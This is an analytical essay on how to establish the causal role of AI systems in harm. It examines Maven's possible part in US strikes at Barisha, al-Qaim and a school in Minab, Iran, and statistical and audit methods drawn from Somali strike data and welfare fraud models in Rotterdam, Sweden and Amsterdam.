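NPR sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained a redacted copy of the military's assessment. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the last minute from it. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection. It turned toward the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres before anyone tried to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. NPR calculated that even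 at 15 miles an hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react. The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat.

They also faulted the outside evidence because the photographs had no metadata, the embedded record of when and where a picture was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, written by a member of Airwars' staff, points out that social media and messaging services routinely strip it out. Airwars had found no demand for metadata in 93 earlier requests from military reviewers. If reviewers consistently required it, few victims would ever gain the official acceptance that al-Rawi's family received.

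The Pentagon opened a second review, as NPR (2024) reported, but has not released the results. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, does not include Barisha in its updates on older cases. Those updates list only incidents where the military accepted that it had harmed civilians, so the review may be unfinished, or the military may have rejected the claim again.

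Manson supplied the evidence about AI in her 2026 book, *Project Maven*. According to Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), most American surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), a version for Airwars, Shabibi credits Manson's book with first revealing the software's role and also compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival.

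Manson's book deserves considerable trust. Kraus (2026) notes in a review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, that the book draws on hundreds of interviews and often sets out conflicting views, though readers might wonder whether officials sometimes gave Manson a curated picture. People who worked on Maven had an obvious reason to remember occasions when it detected something that humans had missed, but much less reason to invent a role for it in an attack with disputed civilian victims. Their recollections are also hard to check, because Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. NPR could sue for the assessment of the attack, but not for the project's own files.

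The book and the military's assessment may also describe different vehicles. Troops were watching the van by 11:26, so if it was the vehicle that people had missed, Maven must have detected it earlier. Shabibi treats them as the same, which is plausible, but one local outlet reported that US forces had targeted many moving cars that night. The time and position of the detection would show whether Maven had detected the van.

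The timing also affects how much difference the detection made. At 15 miles an hour, the van would have covered the 344 metres to the ground troops in less than a minute. The troops would probably have noticed it soon even without an alert, and might have fired anyway, so Maven's role is doubtful on the but-for test. But if the commander acted on the detection, it still contributed to the attack. The software may not have made a mistake, since there was a vehicle on the road. If Barakat is right, people made the error when they judged the van's occupants to be hostile.

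### Comparing the links

| Claim | Al-Qaim, 2024 | Barisha, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A known actor caused the harm | The US accepts that it killed one civilian | The US accepts that it killed two men but calls them combatants |
| The actor had the system | Central Command confirmed it | Manson reports it |
| The system was in use for the task | Moore described its use for that night's strikes | Manson reports its use during the raid |
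| Its output entered this decision | No direct evidence | Manson reports a detection before the commander called in the attack |
| The output made a difference | Unknown | Possible, but troops might have seen the van anyway |
| A named company supplied the part that mattered | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence about the victim is better in the al-Qaim case, while the evidence about the software is better in the Barisha case. For al-Qaim, there are reasonable grounds to believe that Maven helped compile that night's targets, but not that it found this particular target. For Barisha, the reported detection is tied to a particular event, so a fact-finding mission could probably find reasonable grounds to believe that the detection contributed to the attack. The mission should first look for a second source or a record of the detection.

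Neither case identifies the developer. Maven has used models from several companies. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the company's contract ended in 2019. A different firm then maintained them until Apple bought that firm in early 2020. The model that detected a vehicle at Barisha in October 2019 could have been one that Google built and another company maintained, or it could have come from a supplier unrelated to Google.

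## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The official remarks about AI in the al-Qaim case covered a whole night of strikes, but for Minab, people familiar with the American inquiry have told reporters how this one building became a target. Outsiders can compare those accounts with satellite images, video and a list of the dead.

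### Who fired the missiles

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence had gone up between 2013 and 2016, separating the building from the base. The images also show that watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was marked on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. These changes were old and visible from above, but the images don't show who attacked the school.

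According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), eight munitions experts told reporters that a video posted by Iran's semi-official Mehr News Agency on 8 March appeared to show a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel has. John Gilbert of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told TIME (2026) that the colour, cross-shaped wings and small tail fins matched a Tomahawk. But Gilbert said the missile was diving toward a medical clinic beside the base, so the video doesn't show the school being hit. Iran's state broadcaster published photographs of fragments that it said came from the school, but foreign investigators could not visit the site to check.

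The pattern of damage connects the filmed missile to the school. According to an analysis of satellite imagery relayed by Polskie Radio, US missiles hit at least six other buildings on the base, destroying four and striking two in the middle of their roofs. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who had worked on civilian protection, called the strikes "perfectly precise" and thought misidentification was the most likely explanation. A stray missile would probably not have landed squarely on a separate building during such an attack, so someone most likely aimed at the school building believing it was part of the base.

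On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military investigation had reached the same conclusion. The officials who disclosed it had little reason to invent it, since they were contradicting President Trump, who had blamed Iran four days earlier. Trump kept casting doubt on American responsibility, and in July he suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated" (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN). American responsibility is about as certain as it can be without a formal admission.

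The timing is less clear. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the provincial governor, who put the strike at 10:45 a.m. An injured teacher put it at about 11:16, and the first social media posts date from shortly after 11:30, according to Airwars's record (2026). Most accounts describe two missiles hitting the school, but a spokesman for Iran's education ministry counted three. AP could not verify the number. Because several missiles hit the compound that morning, these details would help an investigator who obtained a strike log find the right entries.

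### Counting the dead

| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, early March | At least 175 | Most of them children |
| Iranian state media, early March | 168 | Everyone killed |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reported in July | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus |
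| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name, 123 of them children |

The figure of 182 probably comes from someone mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children. The prosecutor's lower figure is more credible than government figures usually are in wartime, because the Iranian state had already made 168 a symbol and an official had no obvious political reason to reduce it. The national football team wore the number on pins, and Iran's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168".

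Airwars researchers looked for independent sources for each name on the prosecutor's list. They also reconstructed family trees, which group siblings and connect children with parents who died in the same attack. Their work also corrects the many headlines that described a girls' school. Boys studied on the ground floor and girls upstairs, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

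### How Maven handles a target

Palantir's Maven Smart System collects satellite images, radar data, reports from human sources and other feeds in one program. Readers can use Albergotti's (2026) Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, to follow a fixed site such as the Minab base through the process.

People usually create the first record of a site. Analysts study the site over years, US Central Command keeps it on a target list, and military lawyers review the list. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies the "target coding", which classifies the building. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude can scan documents about the site and summarise them for Maven's users. Maven can then suggest targets and help staff rank them and match them with weapons and fuel. Staff assemble the strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes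 instead of hours or days. People review the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack.

Maven can therefore recommend a target that software did not discover. If the record describes a building as part of a naval base, the system can rank it near the top of a list even though children have gone to school there for ten years.

Computer vision could have caught the change by comparing old and new images. But Albergotti's sources said that reviewers commonly request this comparison after they notice an anomaly. A reviewer who sees only a recent image and a label marking the building as military may notice nothing odd, and so may not request one. It is not known whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

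### From Claude to an old record

In the first week of the war, The Washington Post reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. *Iran and the immorality of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, an article in the newsletter Nonzero, concluded from this report and the date of the strike that Claude was "fairly likely" to have played a role in selecting the school. On the blog AI Realist, msukhareva argued that people alone could hardly have prepared and cleared a list of 1,000 targets in a compressed planning cycle.

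Both arguments use evidence about the whole campaign to draw a conclusion about a single strike. Software has the most to add when a target is new or moving, and the school was an old, fixed site. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relayed the Post's report that officials had added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, and noted that it was unclear whether the school was among them.

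On 11 March, The New York Times reported a different explanation, that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, which still labelled the building as military. Investigators had considered whether AI models or "data crunching programs" were to blame, but officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and human error was more likely. A similar error happened in 1999 without a language model. The CIA gave the military wrong data, planners assumed that the agency had verified the site, and American bombs killed three people in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But the officials made their assessment of the Minab strike less than two weeks after it happened, when investigators still didn't fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command.

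Albergotti was more definite a week later. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign blamed the many people who compile target lists. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer analysis of the imagery or a simple web search would have turned up the school. Much of the article describes what would normally have happened to such a target, so it is useful evidence about procedure but weaker evidence about what staff did with this building.

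On 26 March Kevin Baker argued in The Guardian that the question about Claude distracted from decisions people had made to speed up the "kill chain", the steps between detecting something and destroying it. In the passage that Longreads quotes, Baker points out that the school was on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings, and writes, "Nobody searched. At 1,000 decisions an hour, nobody was going to." Whether that rate left time to search depends on how many people shared the work. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, but 200 people would have 12 minutes, which is plenty for a web search. Analysts could also have searched in the years before there was any hurry.

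*Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Vesti on 27 June, summarises a Bloomberg report. According to that report, an intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets had noticed the changes at the site several years before the war and entered a note in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the military chose targets, so the note never reached commanders. On 2 July AP, citing a US official, reported that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before. The agreement between the two reports makes the account more credible, though Bloomberg and AP may have spoken to the same person.

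CNN then reported that people had ignored warnings as well. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly shown alerts that old intelligence needed to be re-verified. Cohen wrote that senior commanders had bypassed such warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders had done this for "expediency". The New Arab also mentions that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings did not reach the database. This could be a second missed warning or another description of the analyst's note.

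Bloomberg published a longer investigation in September. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) recounts its main points, which came from people involved in the internal review. Military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

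Other summaries oversimplified this. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, names one cause, but the article lists overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts, citing officials involved in an unreleased review. The Pentagon had not publicly assigned blame. EconoTimes is more careful and notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

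These reports contain three different claims about AI, and the evidence for them is far from equal.

### Did a language model pick the school?

The evidence for this claim is the Post's report that Claude was used inside Maven and that Maven suggested hundreds of targets. No insider has said in a published account that Claude selected, ranked or even summarised anything about the school.

The evidence against it is much stronger. Baker quoted a former senior official who said the building had been on a target list for years. The wrong label apparently dates from 2016 or earlier, when the building was still part of the base. msukhareva dates Claude's integration into Maven to 2024, so a language model can't have been the source of the label. The New York Times also wrote that Claude does not directly create targets, although it works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest".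 heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* already concluded in the spring that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role.

Claude might still have played a smaller part. An officer could have asked it for a summary of the documents on the site before the strike, and a summary based on the old record would have repeated the mistake. Nobody has reported that this happened, and an investigator would need the log of requests to the model and its answers to find out. Claude very probably did not choose the school, but without that log, the claim that it contributed in some way is unsupported.

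### Did Maven recommend it?

The sources for this claim were involved in the review and described a specific step in the handling of this target. Their account fits what others have said about the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Albergotti also wrote that Maven can suggest targets.

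However, all the direct evidence comes from one news organisation's anonymous sources. Nobody has published the list of recommendations or a log showing when the school was added to it. The earlier opinion that new technology was an unlikely cause doesn't contradict the claim, because a tool can work as designed and still pass on a false record.

There are probably reasonable grounds to believe that Maven recommended the site. If officers acted on the recommendation, Maven contributed to the deaths, even though the original mistake was in the record.

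It is harder to tell whether the school would have survived without Maven. The IRGC navy was a top target of the campaign and the building had been on a list for years, so planners might have attacked it anyway. The answer depends on how the building got from that long list to the list for the first morning, which is not known. If planners had already decided to destroy the whole base, Maven's suggestion may have changed nothing. If they used Maven's ranking to choose among thousands of old entries, the recommendation could be the reason the school was hit that day. Maven would be a cause under the but-for test only in the second situation.

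As in the invented case of the clinic, the record was false, so the recommendation does not necessarily show a defect in the tool. A critic could still argue that a targeting system with access to recent satellite images should be designed not to rely on a ten-year-old label. That argument would need evidence of what Maven could compare automatically and which features its users had turned on.

### Did speed and trust weaken the checks?

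Bloomberg's sources described some Central Command staff as trusting the software too much to look for errors, while CNN's described senior commanders who saw warnings of possible errors and accepted the risk. Both could have happened, but the commanders' decision is poor evidence of overconfidence in software, because the software was producing the warnings.

The evidence for haste is fairly good. Three people told CNN about the ignored warnings, and The New Arab reported that analysts had not finished updating all the information before the war began. It is less clear that Maven's speed was responsible, because a tool that saves time on planning also leaves more time for checking. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and re-checking each one took half an hour. That would be 300 hours of work, or six hours for 50 analysts. The true numbers are secret, but the intelligence agencies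 have dozens and perhaps hundreds of analysts helping commands to develop targets. If the job was close to this size, commanders could have used some of the saved time for it.

The poor checking also had causes that had little to do with AI. Bryant told AP that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's deep cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection centre had stopped it from updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. But the list was already out of date when Bryant worked there, and AP did not report whether the school was on it. An up-to-date list might have saved the school whether or not Maven had recommended it as a target.

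The claim about trust depends almost entirely on Bloomberg, but it may rest on more than the opinion of a few insiders. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing a second Bloomberg article from 15 October, says that the unpublished inquiry report finds an "overreliance on AI". If that is accurate, the military's investigators reached this conclusion after interviewing the people involved. Until the report is available, the provisional judgment is that haste more likely than not weakened the checks, and that trust in Maven plausibly made this worse.

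### Humans or Maven

Albergotti's article and Bloomberg's investigation mostly agree, although Albergotti's headline appears to contradict the investigation. In both accounts, people left a false record in the database and other people approved the attack. Albergotti never denied that Maven could suggest targets, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven acted alone.

The accounts disagree about whether the software contributed to the error. Albergotti wrote that the early speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong". That is true of the theory that Claude chose the school. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, AI did contribute to the strike, because officers trusted its recommendation too readily.

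On this point Bloomberg's evidence is better. Its sources were involved in the review and spoke roughly six months after the strike, while Albergotti's spoke in March and were partly inferring from normal practice. Each group may also have had its own interests. Jack Shanahan, whom Albergotti quotes, was the founding director of Project Maven, though he also warned about becoming "overly reliant on machine outputs". Officers close to the review might find it easier to criticise a tool than to criticise their colleagues.

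The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which EconoTimes notes was his own assessment. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle the disagreement, because in both accounts a person made the decision.

### The UN mission's finding

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran did not name an attacker in its earlier 2026 report, but in September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives a combined toll of at least 178 civilian deaths for the strikes on Minab and Lamerd. The Lamerd strike hit a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people, which leaves at least 156 deaths at the school, the same as the prosecutor's figure. EconoTimes gives the mission's toll for the school as 157.

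Press accounts differ on which war crime the mission meant. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN News report, refers to indiscriminate attacks, as does a passage from the mission quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). EconoTimes quotes the mission as referring to "making a civilian object the object of an attack". That crime requires the attacker to have aimed at something civilian, whereas an attack can be indiscriminate because the attacker did not direct it at a specific military objective.

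Anzalone also writes that the mission concluded that the United States had "intentionally targeted" the school building, rather than hitting it by accident during the attack on the base. An officer can deliberately aim at a building while wrongly believing it is a barracks, as the leaked US finding describes, so the mission's conclusion does not necessarily mean that American officers knew they were bombing children.

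Such a mistake can still be a crime if it was reckless. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and that serious violations are war crimes when individuals commit them deliberately or recklessly. According to Crust News, the mission found that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that leaving the database out of date was worse than "mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

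The UN News account does not mention AI, and the findings that other outlets quote concern the school, the missiles and the database. The mission could reach those findings without settling whether AI contributed. A state is responsible for verifying its targets whether an analyst or a program proposes them, and CNN's reports of ignored warnings would support a charge of recklessness in either case. The finding is of little use to anyone who wants to hold a company responsible, because it does not depend on whether Maven was used. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats the legality of the strike and the use of AI in it as separate questions. Human Rights Watch had asked Congress in March to hold a hearing that would cover the role of AI in choosing targets.

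### The Pentagon inquiry

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. That report is the most likely source of answers to the remaining questions, but Cohen reported that Central Command then kept it and let only a handful of officers see the details.

By early July, the military had also not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, examine all relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace this stage, and that the delay came from failures going back years. Both explanations are possible. The missing review matters to outsiders because it would have gathered in one place what the military could have known about the building before the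 attack.

In 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after a missile killed ten civilians in Kabul. Lawmakers publicly demanded the Minab findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth, asking him to say by 26 October when the report would be published. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the elections of 3 November. By early December, the Pentagon had apparently still not released it.

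## Comparing outcomes and auditing systems

Central Command could not say whether AI had found the target in al-Qaim, and the Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab. Outsiders who can't investigate individual decisions can still compare the harm before and after a force starts using a system. If harm rises, the size of the rise may indicate how often the system contributed. This comparison requires a reliable count of the harm, comparable cases without the system, and some way to tell which cases involved it. Researchers who tried this for US strikes in Somalia had a fairly good count but little of the other information they needed.

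### Maven in Somalia

Maven's computer vision software reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017, the date given in Manson's book. In the November 2026 analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts, which can be divided to get the ratios and the deaths per strike.

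| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the greater number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for about 19. Chance could also explain the change in risk per strike, which rose from one in seven (about nine of the earlier strikes) to one in five (about 31 of the later ones). If the true risk had not changed, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in four.

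Shabibi concluded that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human", and a Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

"No evidence that AI reduced harm" is a much weaker claim than "AI increased harm". Shabibi only had to look for the fall in harm that advocates would predict and not find it. Showing that AI increased harm would also require an estimate of what would have happened in 2018 and 2019 without Maven. The Intercept's article doesn't offer one, and says that establishing AI's role across a large enough sample is "nigh impossible". But its headline, that civilian deaths rose when the military implemented AI, is easy to misread as a claim that AI caused the rise.

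### What else changed

The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shabibi acknowledges the change, and adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more.

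The looser rules applied throughout the later period but only in the last eight or nine months of the earlier one. The Intercept's *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks* (2019) reports that Amnesty International blamed these rules for fatal mistakes. The deaths Amnesty documented include three civilians killed on 12 November 2017, shortly before Maven arrived. People also kept making mistakes that can be explained without software. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* describes a Pentagon file that attributed the deaths in a 2018 strike to faulty intelligence and rushed targeting by an inexperienced team.

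A better comparison would leave out everything before March 2017 and compare the rest of that year with 2018. The looser rules would then apply to both periods. With fewer strikes, the result would be less precise, but this would remove the most obvious rival explanation.

The comparison would still not separate strikes that used Maven from strikes that didn't, because nobody outside the military knows which ones used it. Kraus recounts from Manson's book that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found, with a contractor's help, that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. According to Airwars, Moore's remark in 2024 was the first time the US military had publicly linked individual strikes to Maven, so there is no such statement about strikes in Somalia in these years.

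Two hypothetical histories show how little the totals can establish about Maven's role in civilian harm. In both, each strike before December 2017 has a one-in-seven (14%) chance of harming civilians, and forces use Maven in half of the later strikes.

- The looser rules make no difference, but Maven doubles the risk to 29% wherever forces use it. The average for the later period is 21%.
- The looser rules double the risk to 29%, and Maven brings it back down to 14% wherever forces use it. The average is again 21%.

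Both fit the published figure of more than one in five. Maven caused deaths in one history and prevented them in the other.

The strike counts may also include strikes that the United States did not carry out. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) examined why Airwars' yearly total rose from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023. US-acknowledged strikes rose only from 13 to 15. The rest were allegations, some of which probably concerned Turkish or Somali drones. New America warned that criteria broad enough to include such allegations make the data less useful for comparing periods of the same war. The problem was probably smaller from 2015 to 2019, since 2023 was the first year in more than a decade in which alleged strikes outnumbered declared ones.

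The Somalia figures are therefore a good reason to ask Maven's advocates for their evidence, but not to conclude that the software made any strike more dangerous.

### The probability of causation

Epidemiologists use a simple formula to get from a comparison of groups to a statement about one case, and lawyers have borrowed it for claims about toxic exposure:

PC = (RR − 1) / RR

The probability of causation (PC) is the chance that a harm which occurred with the system would not have occurred without it. RR is the rate of harm with the system divided by the rate without it.

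Suppose that 1,000 strikes without a targeting system harm civilians in 100 cases, and that 1,000 similar strikes with the system harm civilians in 150. RR is then 1.5. Of the 150 harmful strikes, 100 would have been expected anyway and 50 are extra, so the probability that the system caused the harm in any one of them (PC) is 50 in 150, or one third. If 200 of the strikes with the system harm civilians instead, RR is 2, half of the harmful strikes are extra, and PC is one half. A claimant who has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities needs a PC above one half, which requires an RR above 2.

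For Somalia, the formula gives very different results depending on the rate used, so lawyers for a bereaved family and for a supplier could each take a favorable number from the same table. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by a factor of about 1.4, which gives a PC of 29%. Total deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, which gives 68%. If Maven affected only how well each strike was aimed, the rate per strike is the relevant measure. If it also found targets that nobody would otherwise have attacked, the total is more relevant because it includes deaths from the additional strikes.

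Neither number is usable, because the formula assumes that RR reflects only the effect of the suspected cause, not other changes. If the looser rules alone raised the risk per strike by 40%, Maven's own ratio is 1 and its PC is zero. The formula also assumes that the case is typical of the group, and the bombed house in the earlier example was not.

Even a correct ratio can understate a system's role in the harm. If the system prevents 30 of the original 100 harmful strikes by spotting civilians whom people missed, but causes 80 new ones, the total is again 150. The formula again gives one third, although the system caused 80 of the 150 strikes, or 53%. The formula also follows the but-for test, so it misses outputs that contributed without being decisive. When the question is whether the system contributed, PC is therefore a minimum, provided that the ratio is correct.

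### Rotterdam: the model without the outcomes

Someone who can run the system no longer has to guess what else changed. The clearest examples come from welfare offices. Between 2017 and 2021, officials in Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to score welfare recipients' risk of fraud. Each year they investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients. Investigators could search people's homes, and some people lost part or all of their benefits over small errors.

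Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the system and published its findings with the magazine WIRED in 2023. The city released the source code, the list of 315 inputs and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of it instead. The reporters then found the real records, without names, in the charts' source code.

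To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the records, marking everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. It flagged about 1.25 times as many people in the copy where everyone was marked as a woman. Nothing else differed between the copies, so this ratio reflects a causal effect. By the formula, at least a fifth of the people flagged when marked as women would not have been flagged if marked as men.

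The reporters also compared people as they appeared in the data, and their results show that this simpler comparison can mislead. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common above the high-risk threshold as in the data overall, but when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor fell to 1.09. Much of the gap therefore came from other things that tend to go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship. For gender, the simpler comparison understated the effect. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real records but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, so other differences had been hiding about half of the effect. Shabibi had only the simpler kind of comparison for Somalia and could not tell which way it was distorted.

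Age mattered most and could, on its own, raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. The reporters also built profiles to test combinations of traits, and the model was more than five times as likely to flag their "migrant mother" as it was to flag a single Dutch man.

The city withheld the result of each past investigation, so the reporters could show that the model scored women higher, but not whether the women it flagged had broken the rules more or less often than the men. The city's own evaluation suggested that a high score was weak evidence of fraud, since the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection.

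Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. The city had already suspended the system in 2021 after a critical outside review, according to WIRED's own text on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gets the order wrong by crediting the 2023 investigation with eventually forcing the suspension.

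### Sweden: the outcomes without the model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused to release its code or its list of inputs, or to say how many people its model had flagged. Reporters instead got data that the agency's supervisory body had collected for a critical report. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, the dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017 over an allowance for parents who stay home with a sick child. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

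These data are much better than the Somalia counts because they include a random group, which shows how often applicants made mistakes when no model had chosen them, in the same year and under the same rules. Women in that group made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. Among people whose applications contained no mistakes, the model was more than 1.7 times as likely to flag women as men. The nearest equivalent in Somalia would have been a set of strikes, chosen at random, that officers planned without Maven.

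With an RR of 1.7, the formula gives a PC of about 41%. Roughly four in ten of the women the model wrongly flagged would not have been flagged if it had flagged such women at the same rate as men. The figure doesn't show which women these were, or that gender was an input, because the model may have relied on something that differs between women and men, such as income. The reporters could not check this because the gender and income data came in separate tables that they couldn't merge. They say they had the opposite problem in the Netherlands, where they had the model but not the outcomes.

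The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that wrongful selection is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This doesn't rule out a contribution by the system, just as Moore's assurance about human checks on Maven doesn't, and the investigation is itself a burden.

Evidence about outcomes alone was enough to prompt a regulator to inspect the system. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, Sweden's data protection authority began its inspection in June 2025. The welfare agency stopped using the system during the inspection, but said its reason was to check whether the system complied with the EU's new AI law. The data protection authority closed the case that November.

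### Amsterdam: both, and a human baseline

In Amsterdam, reporters could finally examine both the model and its outcomes. The city had designed a system called Smart Check to screen welfare applications, and when Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents and code, the city complied at once. Smart Check scored each application on 15 features and sent any that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual results, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and sent back the totals.

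Unusually, Amsterdam had also measured the errors of its own caseworkers. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. Without that baseline, an outsider would have seen that the model was biased, but not that the caseworkers it replaced had a different bias. This matters for a foreign man whom the model wrongly flagged, because a caseworker might well have let his application through.

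Even with full results, the choice of error rate can reverse the conclusion. Among applicants who didn't merit investigation, the first model flagged 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of the Dutch. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. Each group could cite one of these comparisons to argue that the model treated it worse.

The city adjusted the training data, and the bias against foreign applicants largely disappeared in tests. But when the city used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city shelved the project that November. An audit of a system before its use is therefore weak evidence of what the system did afterwards,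 and so are a supplier's test results for a targeting tool.

During the pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. An army that moves all its target planning onto one platform likewise has no other planning to compare with the platform's.

| Investigation | Could run the model | Had outcomes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | No | Yes, reported deaths and injuries | An earlier period with partly different rules |
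| Sweden | No | Yes | A random sample from the same year |
| Rotterdam | Yes | No | The same people with one trait changed |
| Amsterdam | Yes | Yes, as totals from the city | Caseworkers, until the pilot |

### Re-running one decision

The formula gives only a probability for an individual. Someone with the model and that person's data can often test the case directly. They run the version used on the day of the decision with the recorded inputs and check that it reproduces the original score. Then they change one input and run it again. Suppose a clerk entered the wrong savings for an applicant in Amsterdam, who scored 0.58, and the correct figure lowers the score to 0.54. The threshold was 0.56, so the model flagged the applicant because of the clerk's error.

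If two inputs are each enough to push a score over the threshold, changing only one leaves the score above it, so the examiner also has to change both together. Some changes produce combinations that are rare in real life, such as a pensioner with a toddler, and the model's score for them may mean little. Where officials investigate the people ranked highest, as in Rotterdam, the examiner also needs everyone else's scores to find the cutoff.

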